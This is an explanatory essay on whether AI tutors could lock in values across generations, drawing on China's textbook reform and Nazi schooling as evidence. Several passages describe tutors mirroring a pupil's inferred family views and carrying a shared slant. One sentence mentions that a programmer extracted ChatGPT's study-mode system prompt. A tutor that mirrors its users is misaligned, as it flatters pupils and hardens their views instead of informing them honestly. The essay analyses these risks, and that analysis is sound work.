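# How AI tutors could lock in values across generations of learners

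## What AI tutors are and what value lock-in would require

An AI tutor is a program that uses a language model to teach a learner through conversation, by explaining, asking questions and giving feedback. A language model is a system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write. Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values persists for a very long time because something has weakened the means of changing it. Philosophers mostly use the term for scenarios involving machines far more powerful than AI tutors. The worry about schooling is that if most children learn from a few AI tutors, those tutors might make children's values more alike, or harden the values each child brings from home, and the children might pass those values on to their own children.

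Schools have always taught values as well as academic subjects, and governments have often rewritten textbooks to try to change what citizens believe. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from human teachers and printed books, so conclusions about AI tutors rest partly on analogy.

### How an AI tutor works

Computer tutors are older than language models. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) recalls that specialists had to write every explanation and feedback rule of early systems such as AutoTutor by hand. Now a developer can make a fluent tutor from a single prompt. Khanmigo, the tutor of the education charity Khan Academy, already reaches millions of students, and El Salvador has a national AI tutoring programme. *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* (Burns, 2026) explains that the older programs picked from scripted replies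 and struggled with unexpected questions, while the newer ones compose an answer, or the next question, to fit what the pupil has just written. A language-model tutor therefore has no complete script that someone could read to find out what it teaches, as they could with an older tutor.

*DeepTutor* (2026), a paper on personalised tutoring, includes close to the simplest AI tutor that would work. The pupil types a message. The program searches a store of course material for relevant passages and puts them in front of the message. It adds the conversation so far and a short instruction to act as a helpful and patient tutor, then sends all of this to the language model, which writes the reply. Suppose a fourteen-year-old asks whether the country's land reform, two generations ago, was just. Any slant in the reply, meaning a consistent lean on questions where reasonable people disagree, has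 to come from the model or from the text it was sent.

The base model is the language model after its first, long training on text. If most of the text about the land reform came from one side's newspapers, the model is more likely to produce that side's account. *The Ethics Engine* (Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos, 2025), a thesis on giving psychological questionnaires to language models, reviews earlier tests in which different companies' models showed distinct profiles that stayed consistent when the tests were repeated. In the same literature, answers could also change greatly with the wording of a question or the persona in the instructions. Those tests used finished products, so they cannot separate what came from the base model from what came later.

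The next step is further training on example conversations and on people's ratings of the model's answers. Google's team did this for teaching in *LearnLM* (2024). Each example conversation opened with an instruction describing a way to teach. Raters then scored new replies by how well they followed such instructions, and the team used those scores to train a second model that graded replies during a final round of training. The team chose not to settle on one definition of good teaching, because subjects, cultures and philosophies differ too much, and left that choice to teachers and developers. This flexibility applied only to teaching method. The team also mixed its teaching data into the general training of Gemini, Google's main model, and that general training mostly shapes an answer about land reform.

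Before taking this approach, Google's team fine-tuned a finished model for teaching. *TeachLM* (2025) reports that the team shifted its focus to making models follow whatever teaching instructions a teacher or developer writes, partly because fine-tuned models are expensive to maintain while base models improve so fast. If other developers reach the same conclusion, many tutoring products will be built on a handful of general models, and a slant in one model could appear in every product that uses it.

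The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the operator, which might be a company, a ministry or a school. The model receives it before the pupil writes anything, and in Google's design it outranks the pupil's later requests. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced a version of ChatGPT that ran on such instructions, which the company had written with teachers and other specialists. OpenAI planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. The programmer Simon Willison got the chatbot to print the instructions, and the extract in his post *OpenAI: Introducing study mode* (2025) is mostly about teaching method. The model should find out the pupil's level, assume a 10th-grade student if the pupil doesn't answer, and use hints and small steps so that the pupil discovers the answer. This is harmless with a quadratic equation, but guiding questions about the land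 reform have to lead to some conclusion, which either the operator or the model's training determines. An operator can also rewrite the prompt for every pupil overnight, far faster than a committee could revise a textbook.

Curriculum material reaches the tutor through the search step. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) describes a tutor for beginner programmers, whose designers wanted it to base its replies only on authorised course content. Whoever authorises that content has much the same power that ministries have long had over textbooks. If an approved history chapter leaves out the evictions that followed a land reform, the tutor may leave them out too, unless the model supplies them from its training.

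Memory varies most from product to product. David and Ghosh (2025) say in *IntelliCode* that tutors typically keep no lasting record of the learner. Their own tutor stores what the pupil has mastered, misconceptions, a review schedule and signs of engagement. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, only 20 had an explicit model of the learner, and 14 of those used it to choose the tutor's next step. General chatbots use a less structured kind of memory. With memory switched on, study mode adapts its replies to past chats, according to *ChatGPT Edu study mode now available*, a notice from California State University, Northridge (CSUN). A record of everything a pupil has typed may reveal a good deal about a family's politics, whereas a list of mastered skills reveals little. The fuller record gives more scope for mirroring, a model's tendency to shift its answers towards the views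 it infers its user holds. For example, a landowner's grandchild and a tenant's grandchild could get different accounts of the same reform.

### Value lock-in, homogenisation and entrenchment

The philosopher William MacAskill popularized the idea of value lock-in in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which defines it as an event after which a single value system persists for an extremely long time. MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which can take many shapes until it sets. *What is value lock-in?*, a video script by A Happier World based on the book, gives the example of China, where many schools of thought competed during the Warring States era. Confucianism won out, and dynasties embraced it until 1912.

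"AGI and Lock-in", by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives a more exact definition. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) Lock-in happens at some moment if, before it, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values, but after it they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Their values can keep changing within that set. MacAskill adopts this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and accepts that there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and ordinary path-dependence, in which early events constrain later ones. Lock-in is then a matter of degree, so we can ask whether tutors would move a society some way towards it.

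That essay describes drastic mechanisms that a tutor does not share: AI systems that enforce a constitution forever, rulers who never die, and designers who choose what a population wants. But MacAskill also observes that values have changed partly because each generation failed to inherit its parents' values, and suggests that moral progress may depend on newcomers who grow up without "too heavy a thumb on the scales". He is writing mostly about artificial newcomers, and the argument is shakier for children, because nobody can set a child's values the way a developer might set a machine's. Still, a tutor that made children's values more like their parents', or that taught every cohort (everyone born, or starting school, in the same year) the values of one period, would weaken the same source of change.

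In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill's book mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids deviation. In the other, cultures compete until the fittest values are the most common. Hanson adds that immortality does not keep values stable, because firms, cities and nations outlast their members but still change their values, and so does software. Companies keep replacing the models that AI tutors run on, so a tutor that leans one way this year may lean another way next year. Lock-in would require the slant to survive those replacements. Hanson also warns that a central authority strong enough to restrain competition between values could itself lock values in. A ministry that allowed only one approved tutor, even for the sake of balance, would run a smaller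 version of that risk.

Two changes could push a society towards lock-in. Homogenisation means that values become less varied across a population. Entrenchment means that people become less likely to move away from the values they start with, whether or not variety falls.

In a hypothetical town, half the children grow up believing that adults must house their ageing parents, and half believe they need not. A tutor slanted towards the first view might turn the 50–50 split into 80–20, which is homogenisation. A tutor that always agrees with each child might instead cut the share who change their minds by the age of 25 from three in ten to one in ten on each side, which is entrenchment. The split would still be 50–50, so a survey of the town would miss the change, and researchers would have to follow the same children for years to find it. Entrenchment is also the more direct route to lock-in,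 because values are not locked in if people agree today but change their minds easily.

### Five conditions for lock-in through tutors

For AI tutors to lock in values, all of the following would have to be true.

1. Pupils use the tutors enough for them to count beside parents, friends, teachers and everything else on a phone.
2. The tutors share a slant, or they mirror their users.
3. This changes what pupils value, beyond what they write to please the tutor.
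4. The change lasts after the lessons stop.
5. It passes to the next generation and resists correction.

Value lock-in depends on a series of conditions, any of which could fail. Every child in a country might use a tutor daily, but only for algebra. Rival tutors might favor different values, which would add variety. A tutor might strongly influence a student's values at sixteen, but that effect might be gone by thirty, after the experience of work and marriage.

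Condition 2 has two branches: a shared slant, which mainly threatens homogenisation, and mirroring, which mainly threatens entrenchment. Reducing one risk can increase the other. For example, if an operator stops a tutor from pushing a single view by letting it adapt to each family, homogenisation becomes less likely but entrenchment becomes more likely.

The fourth condition is hard to judge even for ordinary school subjects. Adak and colleagues found that evidence on delayed retention was especially thin in research on language-model tutors, and that research concerned skills, which are much easier to test than values. There is no direct evidence on the fifth yet, because the first children to learn from these tutors have not yet raised children. Correction could come from parents, teachers, competing products, or operators who notice and fix faults. Correction becomes harder if pupils'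 writing is used to train later models, which creates a feedback loop. Until direct evidence exists, textbook reforms, schooling under dictatorships and persuasion experiments have to stand in for it, and each tests one or two of the conditions.

### How researchers measure what schooling does to beliefs

The methods below estimate what former pupils would have believed under different schooling. This is harder than finding out what they believe now, which researchers can simply ask them.

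Studies often report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers are spread, which lets researchers compare surveys that use different scales. If scores on a scale of trust in government have an SD of 10 points, and a new course raises the average by 2 points, the effect is 0.2 SD. With bell-shaped scores, that would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. An effect in SDs is less useful for studying lock-in because it does not by itself show whether answers have become more alike. The average can rise while the spread narrows, widens or stays the same.

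Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group affected by a reform with the change in an unaffected group. Suppose one province introduces a new civics lesson, and the share of pupils who hold some view rises from 37% in the last cohort before the lesson to 49% in the first cohort after. In a neighbouring province without the lesson, the share rises from 35% to 38% over the same years. The neighbour's 3-point rise serves as an estimate of the change due to other factors. Without the lesson, the first province would have reached about 40%, so the estimated effect is 9 points.

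The comparison is valid only if the two provinces would otherwise have moved in parallel. In *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, Jun and Lee (2024) apply the method to a Chinese curriculum reform that reached provinces at different times. They point out that whether trends are parallel depends on the scale used to measure them. Two provinces that start from very different levels can move in parallel in percentage points but diverge in odds, so they estimate the effect both ways.

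Regression discontinuity relies on a sharp cut-off. If everyone born from 1 September onwards studies the new curriculum, children born on 31 August miss it despite being only a day older than those born on 1 September. Because few people are born on any one day, researchers usually fit a trend on each side of the date and measure the jump between the two at the cut-off. The design is persuasive when nothing else changes at that point. School-entry dates may not meet this condition, because the same date can also make one child the oldest in their class and the other the youngest in theirs.

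These designs estimate how far a share moved. The persuasion rate asks how many people a message won over out of those it could have won: it is the share of people not already holding a view who adopt it because they were exposed to the message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, used it to put studies of advertising, voting and charity on one footing. The formula is:

persuasion rate = (treated share − control share) ÷ (difference in exposure) ÷ (1 − share holding the view without exposure)

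In the civics example, 40% of pupils hold the view without the lesson and 49% hold it with the lesson. If every pupil in the treated group took the lesson and nobody in the control group did, the difference in exposure is 1, and the rate is 0.09 ÷ 1 ÷ 0.60, or 15%. If only half the treated group had taken the lesson, the same 9-point difference would imply a rate of 30%.

Small effects can thus conceal high persuasion rates. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point, when only 10% of voters received it and 80% would have voted anyway. Its persuasion rate is 50%, because it persuaded half of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted. In the real studies they review, the rate was 15.6% for door-to-door canvassing in New Haven in 1998, 11.6% for the arrival of Fox News on local cable, and about 1% for mailed cards urging people to vote.

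The denominator matters for lock-in because the same average effect can mean persuading very different shares of the pupils who don't already hold a view. A tutor that adds 4 points to a view held by 90% of pupils has persuaded four in ten of the rest, compared with one in twenty if the view was held by 20%. The first tutor is much closer to eliminating disagreement. Jun and Lee also define a backward rate, which is the share of people holding the view after the lesson who would not have held it otherwise. In the civics example that is 9 out of 49, or about 18%.

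Both rates assume that the lesson drives nobody away. Suppose that, of every hundred pupils, it persuades 15 and repels 6 who used to agree. The net gain is still 9, and the formula still gives 15%, but the lesson has persuaded 15 of the 60 who were open to it, or 25%. The usual figure is then only a lower bound on the share persuaded, and it does not measure the backlash.

Partial exposure causes a subtler problem. In an example from a companion paper, *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025), about Italians who did not vote for Silvio Berlusconi's candidates, dividing a 5.6-point jump by a 60-point difference in exposure, and then by the 54% left to persuade, gives a rate of about 17%. The paper rejects that number as a valid rate for any meaningful group, because the first division covers only people whose exposure changed at the cut-off, while the 54% covers everyone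 near it. *Identifying the effect of persuasion* (2023) makes the same criticism of the common formula in general, so published persuasion rates are best read as rough estimates.

At this rate, the outcome also depends heavily on the fifth condition. If the civics lesson persuades 15% of the unconvinced in every generation, but each new generation starts again at 40%, the share convinced after schooling stays at 49%. If children instead start where their parents ended, the share rises to about 57% in the second generation and 63% in the third, and passes 85% by the ninth. Both calculations hold the rate fixed, which is a favorable assumption about the lesson's effect. DellaVigna and Gentzkow caution that persuasion rates vary with the quality of the message, the sender's incentives and what people believed beforehand.

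## China's textbook reform of 2004–2010

Between 2004 and 2010, China's government replaced the politics textbooks that senior high school students used in every province except Shanghai. Its documents named the beliefs it wanted students to hold. The reform is therefore a direct test of the third condition for lock-in, that a shared slant changes what students think. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Curriculum and Ideology* that the new textbooks often did change students' views, though the government failed in some of its aims.

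### What the government wanted and what it rewrote

In 2001 the Ministry of Education wrote that schooling should give students "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". In a 2004 memo, the State Council, China's highest administrative body, called the moral education of the young an urgent strategic task. The memo guided the writing of the new politics textbooks. Tian Xinming, who chaired the committee that rewrote them, described the work as "an act at the state level" that would influence a whole generation.

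Cantoni and colleagues drew five aims from these documents. Students were to believe that the rule of law binds their government and to accept "socialist democracy", in which citizens take part in politics while one party keeps power. They were also to prefer an economy in which the state corrects the market, feel that they belong to one nation of many ethnic groups, and care about the environment.

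The new books followed these aims closely. A new section on political participation distinguished orderly from disorderly participation, and counted participation without the Communist Party's leadership as disorderly. The economics volume compared state-owned firms to the pillars of a skyscraper and warned that markets left alone cause waste, instability and wider income gaps. The word "election" appeared 2 times in the old books and 120 times in the new ones, and "democracy" rose from 11 to 282. "Market economy" fell from 208 to 67, although the new books were about a fifth longer.

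The government changed the exams too. For every textbook change it studied, the team found a matching change in the framework for the *gaokao*, the college entrance exam that largely decides which university a student attends. The reform was also supposed to replace rote learning with discussion, but students who used the new books described much the same teaching as students who used the old ones. The two groups therefore differed in what their books contained and what their exam covered.

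### How the staggered introduction isolates the textbooks

Provinces switched textbooks in different years, and each switch applied only to students just entering high school. Those already enrolled kept the old books and sat an exam based on them. Beijing switched with the students who entered in 2007, and neighbouring Hebei with those who entered in 2009.

The team could therefore use difference-in-differences. Hebei's 2006 and 2007 entrants, who all used the old books, serve as the comparison for Beijing's, who used different ones. The team made all such comparisons at once, across 29 provinces and four entry years, with this model:

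student's answer = province effect + entry-year effect + β × (1 for the new books, 0 for the old) + individual variation

The province effect accounts for lasting differences between provinces, such as wealth. The entry-year effect accounts for anything that changed a whole cohort nationwide. β then measures the effect of the new books. An event such as the 2008 Sichuan earthquake would distort β only if it changed the views of students who entered in one year much more than those of students who entered the year before, at the moment the books changed.

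Each province switched to the new textbooks once it had trained its teachers and prepared materials, and richer provinces tended to go first. Because the order was not random, the team checked whether opinion was already changing before the switch, and found almost no sign that it was. Opinion shifted with the first cohort to use the new books. Controlling for school spending and changes of provincial leader made little difference to the results.

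The team also shuffled the introduction dates among the provinces 10,000 times and re-estimated the effects. Only about 2% of the shuffled schedules produced as strong a result for trust in officials as the real one, and about 3% did for the belief that China is democratic. The finding on trust was more robust when the team let each province follow its own trend. The estimate for trust barely changed, but the estimate for the belief that China is democratic fell from 0.21 to 0.12 SD, which could be due to chance.

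### What changed in students' views

In April and May 2013 the team emailed every undergraduate at Peking University, one of China's most selective universities. It offered payment and a prize draw for iPads, and 1,954 students completed the online survey, a response rate of about 19%. Of these, 1,335 had used the new books and 619 had used the old ones. About 94% of the students, when shown pictures of the covers, picked the book that their province and entry year predicted.

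The table gives the main estimates. An index combines several questions, and a plus sign means movement in the direction the government wanted. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the books had no effect.

| Aim | What the survey measured | Effect of the new books | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Trust in government officials and bodies (index) | +0.25 SD | 0.006 |
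| Governance | Belief that officials are public-spirited and bribery is rare (index) | +0.16 SD | 0.015 |
| Democracy | Belief that China is democratic (index) | +0.21 SD | 0.004 |
| Democracy | Doubts about unrestricted democracy and ordinary people's judgement (index) | +0.16 SD | 0.067 |
| Markets | Not regarding a market economy as always preferable | +8.7 points | 0.034 |
| Identity | Inclusive views of ethnic minorities (index) | +0.06 SD | 0.40 |
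| Environment | Support for protecting the environment (index) | −0.16 SD | 0.10 |

Students' trust in the state rose, but their trust in banks, foreign investors, non-governmental organisations and people in general did not change. Trust in local government rose most. On a five-point scale, 24% of students who had used the old books rated their trust in it at 4, compared with 36% of those who had used the new ones, before adjustment for province or year.

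Students rated China as more democratic but were also more doubtful that ordinary people can judge who would make a good village head, a combination that would look odd outside the textbook. In a VoxEU column based on an earlier version of the study, the team estimated the shift in beliefs about Chinese democracy at about 25% of a standard deviation, compared with about 10% for having parents in the Communist Party. The final estimate is 21%, still about twice that family difference.

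The finding that the new textbooks made students more sceptical of markets rests on a single question. About 70% of all the students did not say that a market economy was preferable to any other system, so the new books strengthened a view that most students already held. Students who had used them were also more inclined to put growth ahead of equality and less willing to pay for social welfare. The government had not called for either change in its documents.

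The article's appendix allows a rough check on whether students also became more alike. Answers about trust in each of the six institutions surveyed varied less among students who had used the new books. The standard deviation (SD) for trust in the police fell from 0.86 to 0.75 points, though for the courts it fell only from 0.75 to 0.74. Children of party members rated China as more democratic than other students did, by about 0.15 SD among those who had used the old books but only about 0.04 SD among those who had used the new ones. Both patterns fit homogenisation, but the figures on spread are unadjusted and the smaller family gap could easily be chance.

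### Where the reform failed

The books did not detectably change students' sense of national identity or their views of ethnic minorities. Students' answers to all three questions on the environment moved against the government's wishes, though not by enough to rule out chance. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that the books gave environmental protection little space and that students saw it as a threat to economic growth, another official priority.

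The phrase "Chinese ethnic group" went from 1 appearance to 100, one of the steepest rises in the books, so lack of space cannot explain why the reform failed to change students' views on identity. One possible reason is that students know from their own lives how they feel about their neighbours and their nation, whereas few 16-year-olds have much experience of courts or provincial governments. The study did not test this explanation, but if it is right, an AI tutor would have most influence on subjects that students know only from lessons.

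Evidence on behaviour is mixed. Students who had used the new books were 5.5 percentage points less likely to have bought shares, which fits their scepticism about markets. They were no more likely to have worked with students from ethnic minorities, and the books had no clear effect on voting, party membership or joining political groups. Students in Beijing had few chances to act politically, so the team also used the Asian Barometer, a survey of the wider population. Among Chinese respondents who had finished high school, those whose trust in local government was one standard deviation higher were about 2 percentage points less likely to have joined a demonstration in the previous three years. Only about 3% of respondents had joined one.

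From this, the team calculates that the new books would make students 15–20% less likely to protest or refuse to pay taxes. That figure assumes that trust learned from a textbook affects behavior in the same way as trust from any other source. But people who trust their local government may protest less because it treats them better.

### Persuasion rates and the comparison with mass media

To estimate persuasion rates, the team needed the share of students who would not have held each view without the reform. It used the model to predict how all the students would have answered without the reform, rather than taking the share directly from those who had used the old books, because they came from a different mix of provinces and years.

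The median rate across the questions was 8%, and more than a quarter had rates above 20%. For comparison, the article cites rates of 3–8% for Fox News and 4–5% for Serbian radio in Croatia. It suggests that textbooks may persuade more because students spend so long with them and young people's views are easier to shape.

The textbooks' advantage over mass media is less secure than it first appeared. The VoxEU column reported that the books persuaded around 20% of the students open to persuasion, and concluded that they were much more effective than advertising or mass media. The final article, which used a somewhat different set of questions, reports a median rate of less than half that. This is below the 11.6% that DellaVigna and Gentzkow's review gives for Fox News. A typical message in the new books was therefore about as persuasive as a partisan television channel, though the most successful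 messages were far more persuasive.

Some of the highest rates also need careful reading. On questions with a scale, a student counted as persuaded if their answer reached the median. The rate for trust in local government was 47%, but the median answer was 3 out of 5, and only 23% of students who had used the old books gave a lower score. The new books therefore moved about half of a distrustful minority, rather than half of all students, to a middling answer or better. This still matters for lock-in, because pressure for change often begins with such minorities.

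The article's figures imply that about 64% of students would have been sceptical of markets anyway and that the new books raised this to about 72%. Only about one sceptic in eight owed the view to the books. This share is the backward rate that Jun and Lee define, and it is about half the persuasion rate of 24%.

### How far the findings can be trusted

Peking University students learned their textbooks very well, which could make the effects larger than elsewhere, but they also have a reputation for liberal and critical views, which could make them harder to persuade. In 2014 the team surveyed 347 students who had skipped the online version. The estimates for governance and markets were similar to the online survey's but too imprecise to support firm conclusions, and the estimate for doubts about unrestricted democracy changed sign.

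Students may also have hidden their real opinions. The invitation tied payment to a student ID, and the questionnaire asked for a dormitory address and room number, so respondents had to rely on a promise of confidentiality. Fear alone would not cause a difference between the groups, because both had the same reasons to be careful. But the results would be misleading if the new textbooks had taught students which answers were safe.

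It seems unlikely that the students were simply pretending. About 65% of them gave local government a 3 or lower, and more scored the police at 2 than at 5. Students who disliked risk, and so had more reason to give safe answers, did not show larger effects. It is harder to tell whether the students' beliefs changed or only their sense of what a sensible person says, and the team acknowledges that the second kind of change could itself affect political debate.

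Students might also have been repeating what they had memorised for the exam, although most of the survey questions came from existing social surveys and asked for opinions, and no exam had ever asked students how much they trusted officials. The new exam might also have helped students who agreed with the new books get into Peking University. To test this, the team looked separately at science students, whose politics test had little influence on admission. Their trust in officials still rose by 0.30 SD, and their belief that China is democratic rose by 0.21 SD.

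Among humanities students, who faced politics in the *gaokao* itself, the same effects were 0.45 and 0.51 SD. Their market scepticism rose by 21 points, compared with 4 points for science students. The exam's high stakes may have strengthened the curriculum's effect, but humanities students probably also spent more time on politics and cared more about it. The estimates for these smaller groups are also imprecise.

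Evidence from another subject suggests caution in interpreting what students report after an exam changes. *Impact of introducing "Informatics I" to the common university entrance examination* (2026) tracked Japanese students' ratings of their own computing knowledge. The share who said they had acquired programming skills rose from under 20% in 2024 to about 55% in 2025, when the subject entered the national exam. The paper attributes most of the rise to a change in what students counted as having learned something, because real skill could not have improved so fast. Ratings of one's own skill differ from political opinions, but an exam might also change how students interpret a survey question about democracy. China changed its textbooks and exams together, so the study of its reform cannot separate their effects.

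The last limit is that students were surveyed only about one to four years after leaving school. The effects were similar for the first cohort to use the new books and for later ones, so the change did not vanish right after the exam. Still, nobody in the sample had worked for long or dealt with officials for years as an adult, and the study could not test whether students would pass these views on to their children.

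### What carries over to an AI tutor

The finding applies most directly to a tutor that teaches a slanted syllabus for an important exam. Pupils would have the same reason to learn the approved answers, and a tutor restricted to authorised material would help them practise. Outside information might not protect them much, since the new books had similar effects on students who often got news from foreign websites and on those who rarely did. The books also influenced students even though Chinese students know that politics shapes their curriculum.

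The study is much weaker evidence about a slant that comes from the language model itself. Chinese students were taught the new ideas in a compulsory course and could lose marks for not knowing them. If a tutor favours one side of a land reform while explaining something else, the pupil gains no exam marks for remembering it. The tutor's slant might even run against the approved syllabus, so that their effects partly cancel out.

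Pupils can also converse with a tutor. They can ask it for the best case against state-owned firms, which a textbook contains only if its author included it. Whether the tutor answers fairly depends on its operator and on the law, and China has rules on what AI systems may say. The tutor can also find out which argument a doubtful pupil rejects and try another. The Chinese reform changed what students read but not how their teachers taught, so it cannot show how much conversation would add.

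Cantoni, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in a talk also called *Curriculum and Ideology*, suggest that some nation-building through schools could help polarised democracies find common ground but may be a threat in autocracies. A ministry could use the same AI tutor in either way, and a later government would inherit it.

An AI tutor would also be harder to study. Researchers could count the words in two editions of a textbook and compare students who started high school a year apart, but if every pupil's tutor changed overnight, no group would still be using the old version. A ministry that wanted to measure a new tutor's effect on pupils' opinions could keep a comparison group by introducing the tutor province by province, as China did with its textbooks.

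## Schooling under dictatorship in Nazi Germany and Pinochet's Chile

The Chinese students took their survey within about four years of leaving school, too soon to show whether their new views would last. Evidence from Nazi Germany covers a much longer period. In 1996 and 2006, researchers asked a representative sample of Germans what they thought of Jews. Those who had grown up under Nazi rule, which lasted from 1933 to 1945, had by then lived under other governments for more than half a century. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) found that they were still markedly more anti-Semitic than Germans born earlier or later.

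### What the Nazis taught and what the surveys asked

The Nazis put racial ideology into the whole curriculum. In *Taught to hate*, a short summary of their research, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) quote a mathematics exercise that described Jews as "aliens" and had pupils calculate their percentage of the population (less than 1%). Children also had to join the Hitler Youth, whose training handbook gave 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology, and the regime controlled radio, film and the press. This was far more indoctrination than a new set of politics textbooks would provide. The exercise also suggests that an AI tutor used only for mathematics could still be slanted, although a slant that blatant would have to be deliberate.

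The German General Social Survey (ALLBUS) included seven questions about Jews in both years, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. Three were about whether Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly to blame for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims. The others covered equal rights, shame about German crimes, and how the respondent would feel about a Jewish neighbour or a Jew marrying into the family. In the whole sample, 17% leaned towards blaming Jews for their persecution, and 21.5% leaned against equal rights.

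Voigtländer and Voth averaged all seven answers to measure general hostility. They also counted as a "committed anti-Semite" anyone who gave one of the two most hostile answers to each of the questions on influence, blame and exploitation. Only about 4% of respondents met this definition. They left out people with foreign parents or grandparents, since their families might not have lived in Germany under the Nazis.

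### The effect half a century later

About 10% of respondents born in the 1930s were committed anti-Semites, compared with about 3% of those born after 1950. The table shows the gaps adjusted for sex, education, city size and several other characteristics.

| Birth years | Compared with | Committed anti-Semites | Average hostility (1–7 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930–1939 | Everyone else | +5.8 points | +0.35 |
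| 1930–1939 | Others born before 1950 | +3.9 points | +0.20 |
| 1920–1939 | Everyone else | +4.4 points | +0.37 |

The 5.8-point gap is relative to a share of 3.6% among everyone else. That comparison group includes many much younger people, and Germans born later tend to be less anti-Semitic. A comparison with only other people born before 1950 is probably fairer, and it shrinks the gap by a third. Average hostility in the 1930s cohort is roughly 0.3 standard deviations higher than among everyone else, and roughly 0.2 higher than among others born before 1950. China's new textbooks raised trust in officials by about as much, but the German figures show what remained after fifty years.

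If everyone born in the 1930s received the indoctrination and would otherwise have resembled the other respondents, the persuasion rate is about 6%. The backward rate is much higher, since about six in ten of that cohort's committed anti-Semites would not have become so without a Nazi childhood. By comparison, only about one in eight Chinese market sceptics owed their view to the new books. Even so, about nine in ten people who spent part of their childhood in a totalitarian state did not meet the strict definition of a committed anti-Semite when surveyed.

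Men born in the 1920s are an exception. Like women of the same age, they scored high on average hostility to Jews, but they did not include unusually many committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the Nazi party's combat force, and died in it. In places with more anti-Semitic activity before and during the war, fewer men of this age survived to be surveyed. If this is right, the surveys understate how many young men the regime won over.

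### Whether the gap reflects a Nazi childhood

A survey taken at one time cannot easily separate the effect of birth decade from the effect of age. Gelman (2009), in *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses*, gives the example of Americans in their forties, who were the most Republican age group, perhaps because they had come of age under Presidents Carter and Reagan. To support that explanation, Gelman would want data that followed the same voters for decades. ALLBUS does not follow the same Germans over decades, and nobody recorded what its respondents believed in 1945.

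Age alone is still a poor explanation, because Germans born before 1920 were older yet less hostile, though few of them were left to survey. The size of the peak is less certain. An earlier version of the research, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012), grouped birth years into decades centred on 1920, 1930 and 1940. About 7% of each group were committed anti-Semites, almost double the share among people born after 1950. The 1930 group still had the highest share, but it stood out much less from the other two.

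The 1930s cohort as a whole shows the strongest effect, although its youngest members could have had hardly any Nazi schooling. A child born in 1939 was only six when the war ended. Voigtländer and Voth argue that children show ethnic bias before they start school, and cite the memoirs of a former Hitler Youth leader who recalled absorbing nationalist lessons at five or six. That is plausible, but it means the cohort gap reflects a whole childhood under the Nazis, including whatever parents said at home, rather than the effect of schools alone.

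### Why indoctrination worked best where prejudice already existed

From the 1890s, several German parties campaigned almost entirely on hostility to Jews. They never won many votes nationally, but in some districts they took more than 40%. Voigtländer and Voth averaged each town's vote for these parties over six elections between 1890 and 1912, and matched it with its residents' answers in 1996 and 2006. They then tested whether the gap between the 1930s cohort and everyone else was wider where the parties had done well.

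It was. Their estimates imply a gap of 4.3 percentage points in committed anti-Semitism where the parties had won no votes, and 8.3 points where they had won 10%. So the Nazis also made converts in places with no record of anti-Semitic voting, but only about half as many. (Some of those places had no anti-Semitic candidate to vote for. Leaving them out hardly changes the result.)

Because of this, the same national message made districts less alike, pushing opinion furthest in places that already leaned that way. Among people born in other decades, the share of committed anti-Semites was only about 0.4 percentage points higher in a town where the parties had won 10% than in one where they had won nothing, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Among people born in the 1930s, the difference was about 4.4 points. An AI tutor that gave every child in a country the same slanted answers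 could also widen differences between places, even if it didn't mirror anyone's views.

Nazi schooling seems to have had less effect in towns where more people had voted for the Communists and Social Democrats, who opposed the Nazis. In the 2012 paper's data, in towns with no left-wing vote, Germans born between 1920 and 1939 scored about 0.57 points higher on general hostility than the youngest respondents. The gap was only about 0.12 points in the towns where the left had been strongest, with around 35% of the vote, and Voigtländer and Voth conclude that Nazi schooling had no detectable effect there.

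Several mechanisms could produce this pattern. Voigtländer and Voth favour confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information more readily when it fits what one already believes. They add that a view becomes more attractive when more of one's neighbours hold it. Parents may also have repeated the lesson at home in some towns and contradicted it in others. The data are insufficient to distinguish between these explanations. Another weakness is that ALLBUS recorded where people lived when they answered, which was not always where they had gone to school. Random moves would only weaken the pattern, but some people may have moved to places that suited their views.

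### Separating school from radio, film and the Hitler Youth

German children got the same message from many sources, so the cohort gap does not by itself show which source caused it. Voigtländer and Voth tried to find out by comparing towns by their number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members per head. If radio had been the main influence, the gap should have been largest in towns with many radios. It was not, and neither cinema seats nor party members predicted its size. The estimates were close to zero and fairly precise.

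The article concludes from this that schooling was probably the most effective channel, but the test supports a weaker claim. It shows that living in a town with more radios, cinemas or party members made little difference to children of that age. The effect of a broadcast that reached nearly everyone would not show up in a comparison between towns. The test could not measure the effects of school or the Hitler Youth either, because both were universal, and the youth movement continued after lessons what teachers had begun in class. The remaining influence is a combination of school, youth movement, family and war, and the data cannot separate their effects.

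The German case probably overstates how much an AI tutor could shape students' values in a country where the tutor, the school, the news and the youth club promote different ones. It is closer to a world in which all four promote the same values, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the lessons, which is what matters for a question about tutors.

### Chile after the 1973 coup

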